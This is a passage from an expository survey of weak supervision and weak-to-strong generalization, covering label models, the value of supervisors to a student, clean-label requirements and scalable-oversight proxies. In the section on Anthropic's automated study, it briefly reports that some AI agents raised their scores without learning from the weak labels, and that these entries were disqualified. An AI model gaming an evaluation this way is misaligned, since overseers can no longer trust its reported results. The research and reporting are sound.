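People can look for dependence among hand-written rules by checking who wrote each rule and which words it searches for. Ratner and colleagues list the kinds of dependence they saw among functions written by Snorkel's users. Some functions were variations on the same search pattern. Others used the same text in two forms, such as the original words and their dictionary forms, or drew on databases with overlapping contents.

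In early systems, users had to declare such relationships themselves, for example that two rules were similar or that one corrected another. Zhang and colleagues survey later methods that infer these relationships from the votes or from the rules' source code.

Ratner and colleagues found it impractical to specify dependencies by hand, even with access to the rules, because many users lacked the expertise and the dependencies changed whenever someone edited a rule. Some dependencies also appeared only in particular datasets, for instance when many texts happened to match two different search patterns. Snorkel therefore uses the votes to select likely dependencies, which takes about 15 seconds for 100 labeling functions and 10,000 examples.

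The team tried this on 125 functions that workshop participants had written to find married couples in news articles. Many of the functions were probably redundant. With the selected dependencies, the combined functions reached an F1 of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's functions alone. Part of that gain may come from having more functions. As the four-source example shows, the right dependency cannot always be identified from votes alone, so being able to read the rules is still a useful check.

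With a single small model, as in the OpenAI experiment, there are no pairs to compare and therefore no equations. Adding a second model gives one equation with two unknowns. Repeated answers from one model don't solve this problem, since they can all contain the same mistake.

Several people can provide enough pairs, and label models can work well on their labels. In one of Snorkel's tests, Ratner and colleagues treated each of 102 crowd workers as a labeling function. The workers graded the sentiment of 505 tweets about the weather, with 20 workers per tweet. A text model trained on the label model's output was 65.6% accurate, compared with 62.5% for one trained on an unweighted average of the workers' grades and 68.8% for one trained on hand labels.

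Crowd workers who misread a tweet or hurry through the task probably make many mistakes independently of one another, but experts judging work at the limit of their understanding may tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five reviewers, each right 80% of the time, all approve a piece of code, and that good and bad code are equally common. If they err independently, the odds that the code is good are 4⁵ to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If they all learned from the same textbook and it left out this kind of flaw, five approvals may be no better evidence than one, which would leave the probability at 80%. Unlike programmatic labeling functions, reviewers have no source code that can be inspected to find out which case applies.

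Comparing the reviewers with one another would not help either. Li and Cai prove that disagreements among supervisors contain no information about an error that all of them share. If every supervisor's rating is too high by the same amount, the differences between the ratings are the same as if every rating were correct.

### Majority vote is hard to beat

Given these difficulties, one might skip the label model and count votes. Ratner and colleagues worked out when this costs little. If rules rarely vote, few examples have conflicting votes for the label model to resolve. For independent rules that are all better than chance, the most that perfect weights can add to majority vote's accuracy is

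(average number of votes per example)² × *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the rules' average accuracy. With ten rules that each vote on 3% of examples and are 75% accurate, the limit is 0.3² × 0.75 × 0.25, or 1.7 percentage points. At the other extreme, when every example has many votes from independent rules that are mostly right, majority vote is already close to the best possible result. Label models therefore have most to offer in between, when many examples have a few conflicting votes.

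Snorkel's own applications were roughly in that range. Weighting the votes improved label accuracy by 7.0 points on radiology reports, which averaged 2.3 votes each. Two other tasks both averaged 1.2 votes, but the improvement was 2.8 points on one and 0.1 on the other, so the average number of votes does not fully explain the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in WRENCH when they generated artificial labeling functions with independent errors. The choice of label model mattered more when the functions differed widely in accuracy or voted rarely. As the functions voted more often, all the label models improved and their results converged.

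On real data, weighting the rules by quality has a small and unreliable advantage over majority vote. Across WRENCH's 14 classification datasets, majority vote averages 56.9 before any end model is trained (the average mixes accuracy and F1). Of three methods that weight the rules, only MeTaL does better, at 58.4. The label model from the original data programming method averages 55.5, and Dawid–Skene 53.4.

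The choice of label model can still affect the end model's score. On six Snorkel applications, Ratner and colleagues trained the same end model on the label model's output and on an unweighted average of the votes. Using the label model improved the end model's score every time, by between 0.5 and 5.5 points. The average gain was 3.1 points, and the 5.81% average improvement they report is relative to the scores with unweighted votes. Some label models do worse than a simple vote. On CDR in WRENCH, MeTaL produced a better end model than majority vote, but Dawid–Skene produced a worse one.

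Better labels may not produce a better end model, partly because the end model corrects some label mistakes anyway. A label model that removes only those mistakes improves the labels without improving the end model.

### Which errors the student absorbs

Li and Cai turn this point into a theory of how to choose among supervisors. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, the outputs are numbers and every model's error is its average squared distance from the truth. The simplest student they consider fits the weak labels as closely as its representation allows. Each supervisor's error then has two parts. The student copies the part it can represent and filters out the rest, so

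student's error = error with true labels + copied part.

With one supervisor and a student that can represent the truth exactly, this reduces to the earlier result that the student's gain equals its misfit.

Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors' average error of 5 consists of a component of size 4 and another of size 1. The student would have an error of 2 if trained on true labels. If the student can represent only the small component, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, and training on weak labels helps. If it can represent only the large one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisors'.

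A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better teacher. Here are two invented supervisors for the same student.

| | Copied part | Filtered part | Supervisor's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor X | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Supervisor Y | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Suppose the two supervisors' errors are uncorrelated. The combined labels are most accurate when Y gets 80% of the weight, but a student trained on this mixture copies an error of 0.65. The best mixture for the student gives X 91% of the weight and reduces the copied error to 0.09. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between these two errors can be arbitrarily large, although the absolute difference remains bounded.

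Choosing the supervisor that the student improves on most can also go wrong, because a large filtered error makes improvement easy. A supervisor with a copied part of 3 and a filtered part of 10 has a squared error of 13. If the student's squared error with true labels is 2, its error with this supervisor is 5, and the PGR is 8/11 = 0.73. A supervisor with a copied part of 0.5 and a filtered part of 2.5 produces a much better student, with an error of 2.5, but the PGR is only 0.5/1 = 0.50. So PGR is a poor way to choose between supervisors, even when the student and its ceiling stay the same.

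### The same data, opposite choices

Separating the copied part from the filtered part requires knowing the truth. Li and Cai give an example in which even unlimited unlabeled data cannot replace that knowledge. Each input has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. One supervisor predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v* and the other predicts −2*u* + *z* − *v*. In world A, the true value is *u*/2 + *v*. In world B, it is −(*u*/2 + *v*).

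The inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the students trained on them are identical in the two worlds, but the errors are not.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of the student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of the student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

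In world A, a student trained on supervisor 1 is worse than its supervisor, while in world B it is better. The student's error is 2 in either world with the best weights for that world, but 3 with the weights meant for the other. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and no procedure without true labels can guarantee a lower expected error in both.

A second example avoids worlds that are mirror images, which anyone who knew the subject could tell apart by the signs of the true values. The supervisors are competent in both worlds, since one makes the best possible prediction from *u* alone and the other from *v* alone. The truth is *u* + *v* + 2*z* in the first world and *u* + *v* − 2*z* in the second. Both supervisors have an error of 5 in both worlds, but the student can only output multiples of *u* − *v* + 2*z*. A student trained on the first supervisor has an error of 4.83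 in the first world and 7.5 in the second, and for the second supervisor the errors are reversed. So even someone who knew how accurate both supervisors were could not tell which one to use.

### A label-model condition for the student

The three-source method relied on supervisors making unrelated errors. Li and Cai show that, for choosing what to train on, each supervisor's error must instead be unrelated to the predictions of the students trained on the other supervisors.

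The usual condition does not guarantee this. Suppose the truth depends on one feature and a supervisor's error depends on a second, unrelated feature, but the student can use only their sum. Even a student trained on true labels then gives the second feature some weight, so its predictions are correlated with the supervisor's error.

If the new condition holds, a version of the three-source calculation works again. Let each supervisor's prediction be a multiple *b* of the truth plus an error. The average product of supervisor 1's prediction and student 3's prediction is then *b*₁ times the average product of the truth and student 3's prediction. The same holds for supervisor 2, with *b*₂ in place of *b*₁. Dividing supervisor 1's average product by supervisor 2's gives *b*₁/*b*₂ without any true labels. With at least three supervisors, this method gives every such ratio, provided that every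 student's predictions are correlated with the truth.

One number remains unknown, because doubling every true value and halving every *b* would leave all the predictions unchanged. In the example with positive and negative reviews, the true label was always +1 or −1, so only its sign was unknown. When the output can be any number, setting the scale requires some true labels. Even then, the condition only helps with choosing weights and does not show whether the student will outperform the combined supervisors.

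### How many clean labels it takes to choose

Fortunately, the missing information is limited. Choosing weights for *m* supervisors requires estimating at most *m* − 1 unknown numbers, however many features the student uses. The expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

*V* × (*m* − 1) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of clean labels and *V* is an upper limit, for any input, on the average squared distance between the clean label and a reference prediction chosen in advance. With five supervisors and *V* = 1, 400 clean labels keep the expected extra error at or below 0.01. If the label-model condition for the student holds, 1 replaces *m* − 1 and 100 clean labels are enough. Li and Cai also prove a lower bound that shrinks at the same rate, so no other method of choosing weights could do fundamentally better in the worst case.

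Knowing how the supervisors learned can reduce the number further. If each one is an exact least-squares fit on known features, its predictions reveal part of the truth, leaving fewer unknowns. Nobody has equivalent equations for how a language model or a person learns.

Finding out whether the student will beat its supervisors takes many clean labels when the difference between them is small, since halving the difference quadruples the number needed. The number also depends on how similar the comparisons are. In simulations, about 100 to 110 clean labels were enough for up to 256 comparisons that were duplicates of one another. For independent comparisons, the number rose from 175 for two to 749 for 256.

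These figures assume that the clean labels cover the relevant kinds of input. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a type that makes up 1% of the data. If the supervisors differ mainly on that type, the sample may not help to choose between them.

The theory applies to squared loss and to students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. This includes a linear layer trained on a frozen representation by least squares with fixed settings, but not ordinary finetuning of a whole language model. The theory also doesn't cover the usual classification losses, so it applies to labeling functions only by analogy.

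The paper's experiments all use artificial data and mostly confirm the formulas. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors had a strong structure and 0.70 when they were spread evenly in all directions. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy and value diverge in practice. One could run a first test on existing rule benchmarks by training the same student on each rule separately and comparing the student's accuracy with the rule's.

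### Several language models as supervisors

*DC-W2S* tests a combination of language-model supervisors on questions such as whether reducing the activity of one gene in a cell changes the activity of another. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning, and each step needed a label for whether it was sound. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, voted three times on each step, with different background material in each prompt. Smaller Qwen3 models also continued the reasoning from each step several times and voted "correct" if at least half of the attempts reached the known final answer. A majority vote combined the labels, and another copy of Qwen3-4B learned to score steps from the result.

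The team tested the trained scorer by having it choose the best of eight answers to each question. The chosen answers had an average F1 of 68.5 across four types of cell when the scorer was trained on labels from all the sources, and 66.9 when it was trained on labels from only one of the three judge prompts. Combining sources therefore helped a little, even without a label model to weight them.

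The team also used agreement to choose training data. It measured how much the sources agreed on each step and on the 20 most similar steps, then kept only the labels with high agreement on both measures. Training on these labels, 62% of the total, gave an F1 of about 64 on a type of cell that the scorer had not seen in training, compared with 64.0 for training on all the labels. A different selection of 100,000 chains, balanced across levels of agreement, reached about 64.5.

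Like the consistency and neighborhood filters for a single supervisor, these measures cannot detect a shared mistake. If every source misjudges a type of biological reasoning in the same way, steps of that type end up in the most trusted group. This is a concern here because all the supervisors belong to one model family and three of the votes come from a single model. The three judge prompts also contain the true final answer, which might bias all three votes toward steps that lead to it.

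The experiment is also only partly a test of weak supervision, because one of the supervisors is eight times the size of the student and every source depends on true final answers. It shows that several imperfect supervisors can train a useful scorer, but not that they can supervise a model more capable than all of them.

Other projects, including Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong and EnsemW2S, have combined weaker models to train a stronger one. According to Li and Cai, these methods typically set the supervisors' weights by hand or by rules of thumb. Label model theory would suggest estimating the weights from how much the supervisors agree, but that would only help if their mistakes were reasonably independent or someone knew how the mistakes depended on one another.

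Recent work suggests that language models' mistakes are far from independent. Li and Cai cite Guneet Kohli's 2026 paper on panels of language-model judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. By the standard formula for averaging equally correlated votes, nine votes are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between any two. A correlation of about 0.44 would make nine votes equivalent to two. A label model that assumed independence would greatly overstate the evidence from unanimous agreement among these judges.

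It also matters whether a supervisor and its student make the same mistakes. Li and Cai also cite *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that weak-to-strong gains depend on how well the supervisor and student complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. This fits Li and Cai's theory, since a student is likely to copy mistakes that it can easily represent. If models from one family represent text in similar ways, a slightly less accurate supervisor from another family could be the better choice. Agreement among supervisors would not reveal this, because it doesn't involve the student.

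## Clean labels for tuning, selection and evaluation

Choosing among several supervisors requires some clean labels, and so does training a filter to predict which weak labels are right. Programmatic weak supervision and weak-to-strong generalization both also use clean labels in less obvious ways. Most of these uses would be impossible on a task whose answers nobody could judge.

| Use of clean labels | Programmatic weak supervision | Weak-to-strong experiments | If nobody could judge the answers |
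|---|---|---|---|
| Building the supervisor | People test draft rules on a small labeled set | The small model trains on true labels | People could still supervise, and could write rules without testing them |
| Tuning the student and deciding when to stop | Usually a labeled validation set | True labels from some datasets for tuning, often weak labels for stopping | Weak labels only |
| Choosing a training method | Scores on labeled data | Repeated scoring against true labels | No direct way |
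| Setting the ceiling | The end model trains on true labels | The large model trains on true labels | No ceiling |
| Measuring the result | A labeled test set | A labeled test set | No direct way |

Losing the labels used to build the supervisor would matter least, since human supervisors already have their own judgment. Many published results in weak supervision depend on the labels used to tune the student, so losing those could matter a great deal.

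### Training on the validation set

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that many methods for programmatic weak supervision have only weak labels in their training sets but also use a clean validation set to choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), to decide when to stop training, or to reweight the weak labels. In the eight WRENCH datasets it studied, these validation sets ranged from 178 to 12,000 examples. WRENCH's own scores also depend on them, so the AG News student that recovered 84% of the gap had the help of 12,000 clean labels.

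Someone who has clean labels could also train on them. When Zhu and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa on the validation sets alone, it beat all five weak supervision methods they tested in almost every case.

The team then removed the clean validation labels. In one version, they labeled the validation set with the rules, and in another they used no validation set and picked hyperparameters at random. The students barely outperformed the rules in either version, and choosing hyperparameters with weak validation labels worked no better than choosing them at random.

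A few clean labels were enough to restore the gains. For most datasets, the benefit leveled off at around 30 validation examples per class, or 200 sentences for tasks that involve finding names in text. But training directly on the same labels was a better use of them. The table shows roughly how many clean labels direct training needed to match COSINE, one of the best weak supervision methods, when COSINE used the same labels for validation.

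| Dataset | Weakly labeled examples | Clean labels for direct training to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 20,000 | 20 |
| Yelp | 30,000 | 20 |
| TREC | 4,965 | 60 |
| AG News | 96,000 | 80 |
| SemEval | 1,749 | 90–180 |
| ChemProt | 13,000 | 100–200 |
| CoNLL-03 | 14,000 | 50 sentences |
| OntoNotes | 115,000 | 400 sentences |

COSINE was still ahead with five or fewer clean labels per class. On AG News, for instance, it reached 84.2% accuracy with 20 validation labels in total.

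One can also train on the weak labels first and then continue on the clean ones. This helped in most cases, even with five clean labels per class. Plain finetuning benefited most, and then matched or beat the more elaborate methods. But with 50 clean labels per class (or 500 sentences), starting from weak labels added less than 1% over training on the clean labels alone on six of the eight datasets.

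The most useful clean labels were those that contradicted the rules. Results were best when about half of the clean labels agreed with the weak ones, and were substantially worse when more than 70% did. This makes sense if the student has partly copied the rules, because only a clean label that contradicts a rule, such as a positive label on the review with the horrible aunt, penalizes copying it.

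The training curves suggest that validation matters so much because a clean validation set shows when to stop training. Early in training, RoBERTa matched the true labels better than the weak ones it was learning from, but it later drifted toward the weak ones. Versions of the model with much less pretraining fitted the weak labels sooner and struggled to outperform them at any point, so they had little to gain from stopping at the right time.

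Still, weak validation labels can work. Lang and colleagues' movie-review student did well using only pseudolabels to decide when to stop training. It was a linear classifier on a frozen representation, so it had fewer settings to get wrong and could not easily copy the rule. OpenAI's students also outperformed their supervisors on the language datasets when weak labels were used to decide when to stop, although the team had tuned its settings on other datasets with true labels. The failure that Zhu and colleagues found may therefore be specific to finetuning a whole network with untested settings. They note that using prior knowledge, such as the share of wrong labels, to choose some of the settings might also help avoid it.

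### Tasks where rules replace more labels

The datasets in *Weaker Than You Think* may have made clean labels look unusually powerful. Most of them have few classes, and a pretrained model needs little labelled data to tell good film reviews from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues replied in 2025 with *Stronger Than You Think*, which introduces BoxWRENCH, a benchmark of tasks with more classes, rarer classes or a need for specialist knowledge. They call weak supervision useful for a given clean set if it produces a significantly better model than training on the clean set alone. The weakly trained model can also continue training on the clean labels, a combination that Zhu and colleagues recommended as a baseline.

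On four of six older tasks, fewer than 200 clean labels were enough to match weak supervision, much as in 2023. The newer tasks needed more:

| Task | Clean labels needed to match weak supervision |
|---|---|
| Banking77 (customer questions, 77 classes) | More than 1,000 |
| Amazon31 (product reviews, 31 classes) | More than 1,000 |
| ChemProt (10 classes, by F1) | 800–1,600 |
| Claude9 (terms of service, 9 classes) | Not reached with 200 |

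The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels come to 13 per class on Banking77 (77 classes) and 32 per class on Amazon31 (31 classes). Zhu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 per class were often enough, so much of the difference comes from the number of classes. ChemProt is harder to reconcile, since 800 labels there come to 80 per class. Using F1 instead of accuracy may explain some of this, and better rules may explain more.

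Neither count includes every clean label that a project uses. Zhang and colleagues used labeled development sets to help write rules, and they could also have trained a model on those labels. Zhu and colleagues note that rules cost more than the labels they replace might suggest, because whoever writes them must know the subject and be able to turn that knowledge into a program.

Anyone building a classifier mainly needs to know how many clean labels make rules no longer useful. That number matters much less for weak-to-strong generalization, where the concern is that clean labels might not be available at all. The more relevant result, from 2023, is that several methods that appeared to learn from weak labels alone stopped working without a clean validation set.

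### True labels in OpenAI's experiments

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they scored students against true labels many times while developing their methods. To limit overfitting to their test data, they tuned hyperparameters on smaller models and only 8 of the 22 language datasets, holding out GPT-4 and the other datasets. The GPT-4 results are therefore stronger evidence than if they had tuned on it. But holding them out does not show that anyone could have found the same methods without true labels.

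Burns et al. (2023) did not use true labels to decide when to stop training. On the language datasets, they stopped based on agreement with weak labels on held-out examples, and on chess and reward modeling they trained for a fixed time. They call stopping at the best point according to the true labels "cheating" and do not count it as a valid method.

On the language datasets, cheating gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping on weak labels. Stopping on weak labels therefore captured some of the available gain but missed most of it. The confidence loss made the choice of stopping point less important. For large gaps between supervisor and student, it cut the advantage of true labels over weak ones from about 15 points to about 5. This result is more promising than the cheating scores, because a method that doesn't overfit to weak labels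 depends less on true ones.

On reward modeling, cheating had a smaller effect by itself, but it raised PGR to between 30% and 40% when combined with extra training on the text of the chat responses, without the preference labels. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate true performance.

The team also used true labels to build datasets in which about half of the answers were correct, and the confidence loss relied on this balance. In each batch of training examples, the loss set a threshold so that exactly half of the student's predictions counted as positive, then reinforced the resulting predictions. If the task were to find malicious code and only 1% of examples were malicious, the loss would reinforce 16 predictions of "malicious" in a batch of 32, which would usually contain no malicious examples. Burns and colleagues recommend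 estimating the balance from the weak labels in such cases. That requires no true labels, but a supervisor that overlooks most malicious code would also give a poor estimate of how common it is.

### Anthropic's automated study

True labels had an even larger role in the automated study by Wen and colleagues, where AI agents used them indirectly to search for better methods. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared findings and code. They did not see the true labels, only the PGR that a server returned for each set of predictions.

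The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents worked on predicting which of two chat responses people preferred, with training data from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test data came partly from the same source and partly from the benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The team set aside two further tasks, checking math solutions and checking code, to see whether the agents' methods worked elsewhere.

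For comparison, the researchers tuned four earlier methods:

- training on all the weak labels,
- training on only the confident ones,
- eliciting the student's own answers without labels, and
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor.

The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Part of this success came from giving each agent a different, loosely worded starting direction. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the study, reports that agents without one soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached a PGR nearly three times the human baseline.

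Two of the agents' methods closely resemble techniques from weak supervision. One of them, EM Posterior, is the method with a PGR of 0.78 that recomputes the weak labels. It has four steps:

1. The student, before any finetuning, compares the two responses under several differently worded prompts and in both orders. Its average preference gives a starting probability that response A is better.
2. A small statistical model estimates the supervisor's error rates. These depend on the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two agree. The estimates are those that make the observed weak labels most likely, so no true labels are necessary.
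3. Bayes' rule combines the starting probability with the weak label.
4. The student trains on the resulting probabilities. Its new predictions then help to re-estimate the error rates, and the cycle runs twice.

Suppose the student initially gives response A a 70% chance of being better, but the weak label favors B. On examples of this kind, the supervisor is estimated to be right only 60% of the time. The new probability for A is then

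0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.46 = 0.61,

so the student trains on a label that leans toward A. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the probability would be 0.07 / 0.34 = 0.21, and the weak label would prevail.

A label model makes the same calculation for two conflicting rules, except that here the student supplies one of the votes. EM Posterior avoids the usual need for a third source by assuming that the student's initial preferences are roughly right, so it depends on those preferences being informative.

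That dependence probably explains why the method gained only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4, which is within the noise. The team reports that the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, a starting probability of 0.5 instead of 0.7 would give A a probability of 0.4, and the label would still favor B. The team had asked for a single-letter answer, and a model that reasons before answering might show clearer preferences. The trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97, because it tested EM Posterior, which scored well below that. Anthropic's shorter account nevertheless describes the trial as a test of the agents' most effective method.

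The agents' other method from this family, called Overlap Density, reached 0.75. It scores each example by four properties and trains on the top half, with the classes balanced:

- whether a simple classifier can predict the weak label from the student's internal representation,
- whether similar examples have the same weak label,
- whether there are many similar examples, and
- whether the supervisor is moderately confident, at around 89%.

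The method compares examples with similar ones, which makes it closer to the cut statistic. Despite its name, it does not look for examples with both an easy and a hard pattern. Like the cut statistic, it would tend to keep a group of similar examples that the supervisor consistently gets wrong. A high PGR on chat preferences suggests that such errors did little damage there, but it doesn't rule them out on other tasks.

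Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was "essentially" a validation set because submissions were unlimited. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even without cheating. Suppose 100 equally good students each have a true accuracy of 70%, and the supervisor and the ceiling are 10 points apart. On a test set of 1,000 examples, chance typically moves a score by about 1.4 points. The best of 100 independent scores would be about 3.6 points too high, which adds 0.36 to the PGR. The real effect would be smaller because students trained on the same data share many of their mistakes. Some agents also found ways to raise their scores without learning from the weak labels. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions prevented such behavior only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

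Results on tasks the agents had not worked on are better evidence. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code, where the student's initial answers were much less accurate. The team allowed itself to retune hyperparameters for each new task, so true labels may have helped here too.

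Wen and colleagues hope that methods found on tasks with a clear score will also work on tasks without one. The agents' success makes this more plausible in one way, because it shows that a large search can find much better methods than people had. But the search had a score to follow at every step. On the code task, someone without true labels could not have known that the second-best method was doing harm.

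### Substitutes for clean labels

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can directly measure how well a model generalizes to a task if nobody can evaluate its performance on that task. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for direct measurement, each of which replaces the missing labels with an assumption.

The most common proposal is to use easier tasks of the same kind, which people can check. One could train on them, or use them only to tune and compare methods. Training on them requires that what the model learns from easy examples also applies to hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this on six datasets. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

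probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Each dataset was sorted into ten levels of difficulty. Models finetuned on a single level and tested on the others did best on neighboring levels. The benefit shrank as the distance grew, and some models ended up worse than before finetuning.

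People may also misjudge which tasks are easy for language models. Measures such as school grade and expert ratings had little relation to how difficult questions were for the models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between difficulty and answer length on one set of math problems, and on several other datasets questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier. Kordi and colleagues cite a more hopeful earlier study, by Hase and others in 2024, in which training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data.

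Using easy tasks only to choose a method requires a weaker assumption, that the same method is best on easy and hard tasks. None of these experiments tests this assumption directly. But in Anthropic's study, a method that did very well on chat preferences was harmful on code, and the change from checkable to uncheckable work could be larger than the change from chat to code.

Some methods avoid external labels by looking for answers that are consistent with one another or with the model's internal state. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods alongside training on easy tasks and found none reliable. When the task was to judge the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Training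 on number comparisons worked fairly well for detecting malicious commands with a 70-billion-parameter model (an AUC of 0.87), but much less well with an 8-billion-parameter one (0.67).

Even the label-free methods used some true labels in these tests. Several of them find a direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, but they don't show which end is "true". The team chose the end that gave the better score, and chose which layer of the network to read by how well one method worked on labeled math problems. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, where such checks are impossible, a method could fail without anyone noticing.

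Another substitute is to wait for the outcome, since a forecast about next month needs no expert to grade it once the month is over. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the outcomes of real events. This improved the model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, by 27%. The trained model also outperformed a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

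This works only if outcomes arrive in time and the questions that get answers resemble those that don't. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on predictions about the following day, and discards questions that have no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, which were 35.65% of the total on average. If disputed or complicated events take longer to report, the model trains mostly on simple ones. Many questions about AI systems also never resolve by themselves. For example, waiting may reveal that a program crashed, but not that it contains a flaw nobody has triggered. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that waiting for the label defeats the purpose when the outcome is a catastrophe.

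They suggest using completed research instead. A model whose training data end before a project was finished can try to predict the result or continue the work, and the evaluators already know how the project turned out. The supply of such projects is limited, but testing older models enlarges it. The method assumes that the results are correct and did not leak into the training data.

Their other proposal is to have non-experts supervise a model on a task they can't judge well, then have experts grade the outcome, with the experts' judgments treated as the truth. This gives a real supervisor, a real student and labels that are good enough to score both. It also includes human mistakes, which are missing from the small model's supervision in OpenAI's experiment. The assumption is that a method which helps non-experts approach the level of experts would also help experts supervise a model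 that surpasses them. That could fail if experts share a mistake, because they would then grade it as correct.

Experts may also be unable to judge a whole answer but still know that part of it is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) builds on this idea with complementary labels, which rule out one answer without giving the right one. A heart specialist might not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure it isn't heart disease.

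Complementary labels can even be used to measure accuracy. Suppose each question has four possible answers and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that is right 70% of the time is wrong 30% of the time, and about a third of its wrong answers will be ones the expert ruled out, so it gives a ruled-out answer about 10% of the time. An evaluator who observes that 10% rate can estimate the model's accuracy as 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. An equally precise estimate here takes about four times as many complementary labels as ordinary ones.

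The calculation assumes that experts rule out wrong answers at random. They will more often rule out obviously wrong answers, which a capable model rarely gives. If a model is 70% accurate but experts rule out only 5% of its answers, the formula puts its accuracy at 85%. The error will be largest where the model's mistakes are hardest for experts to see.
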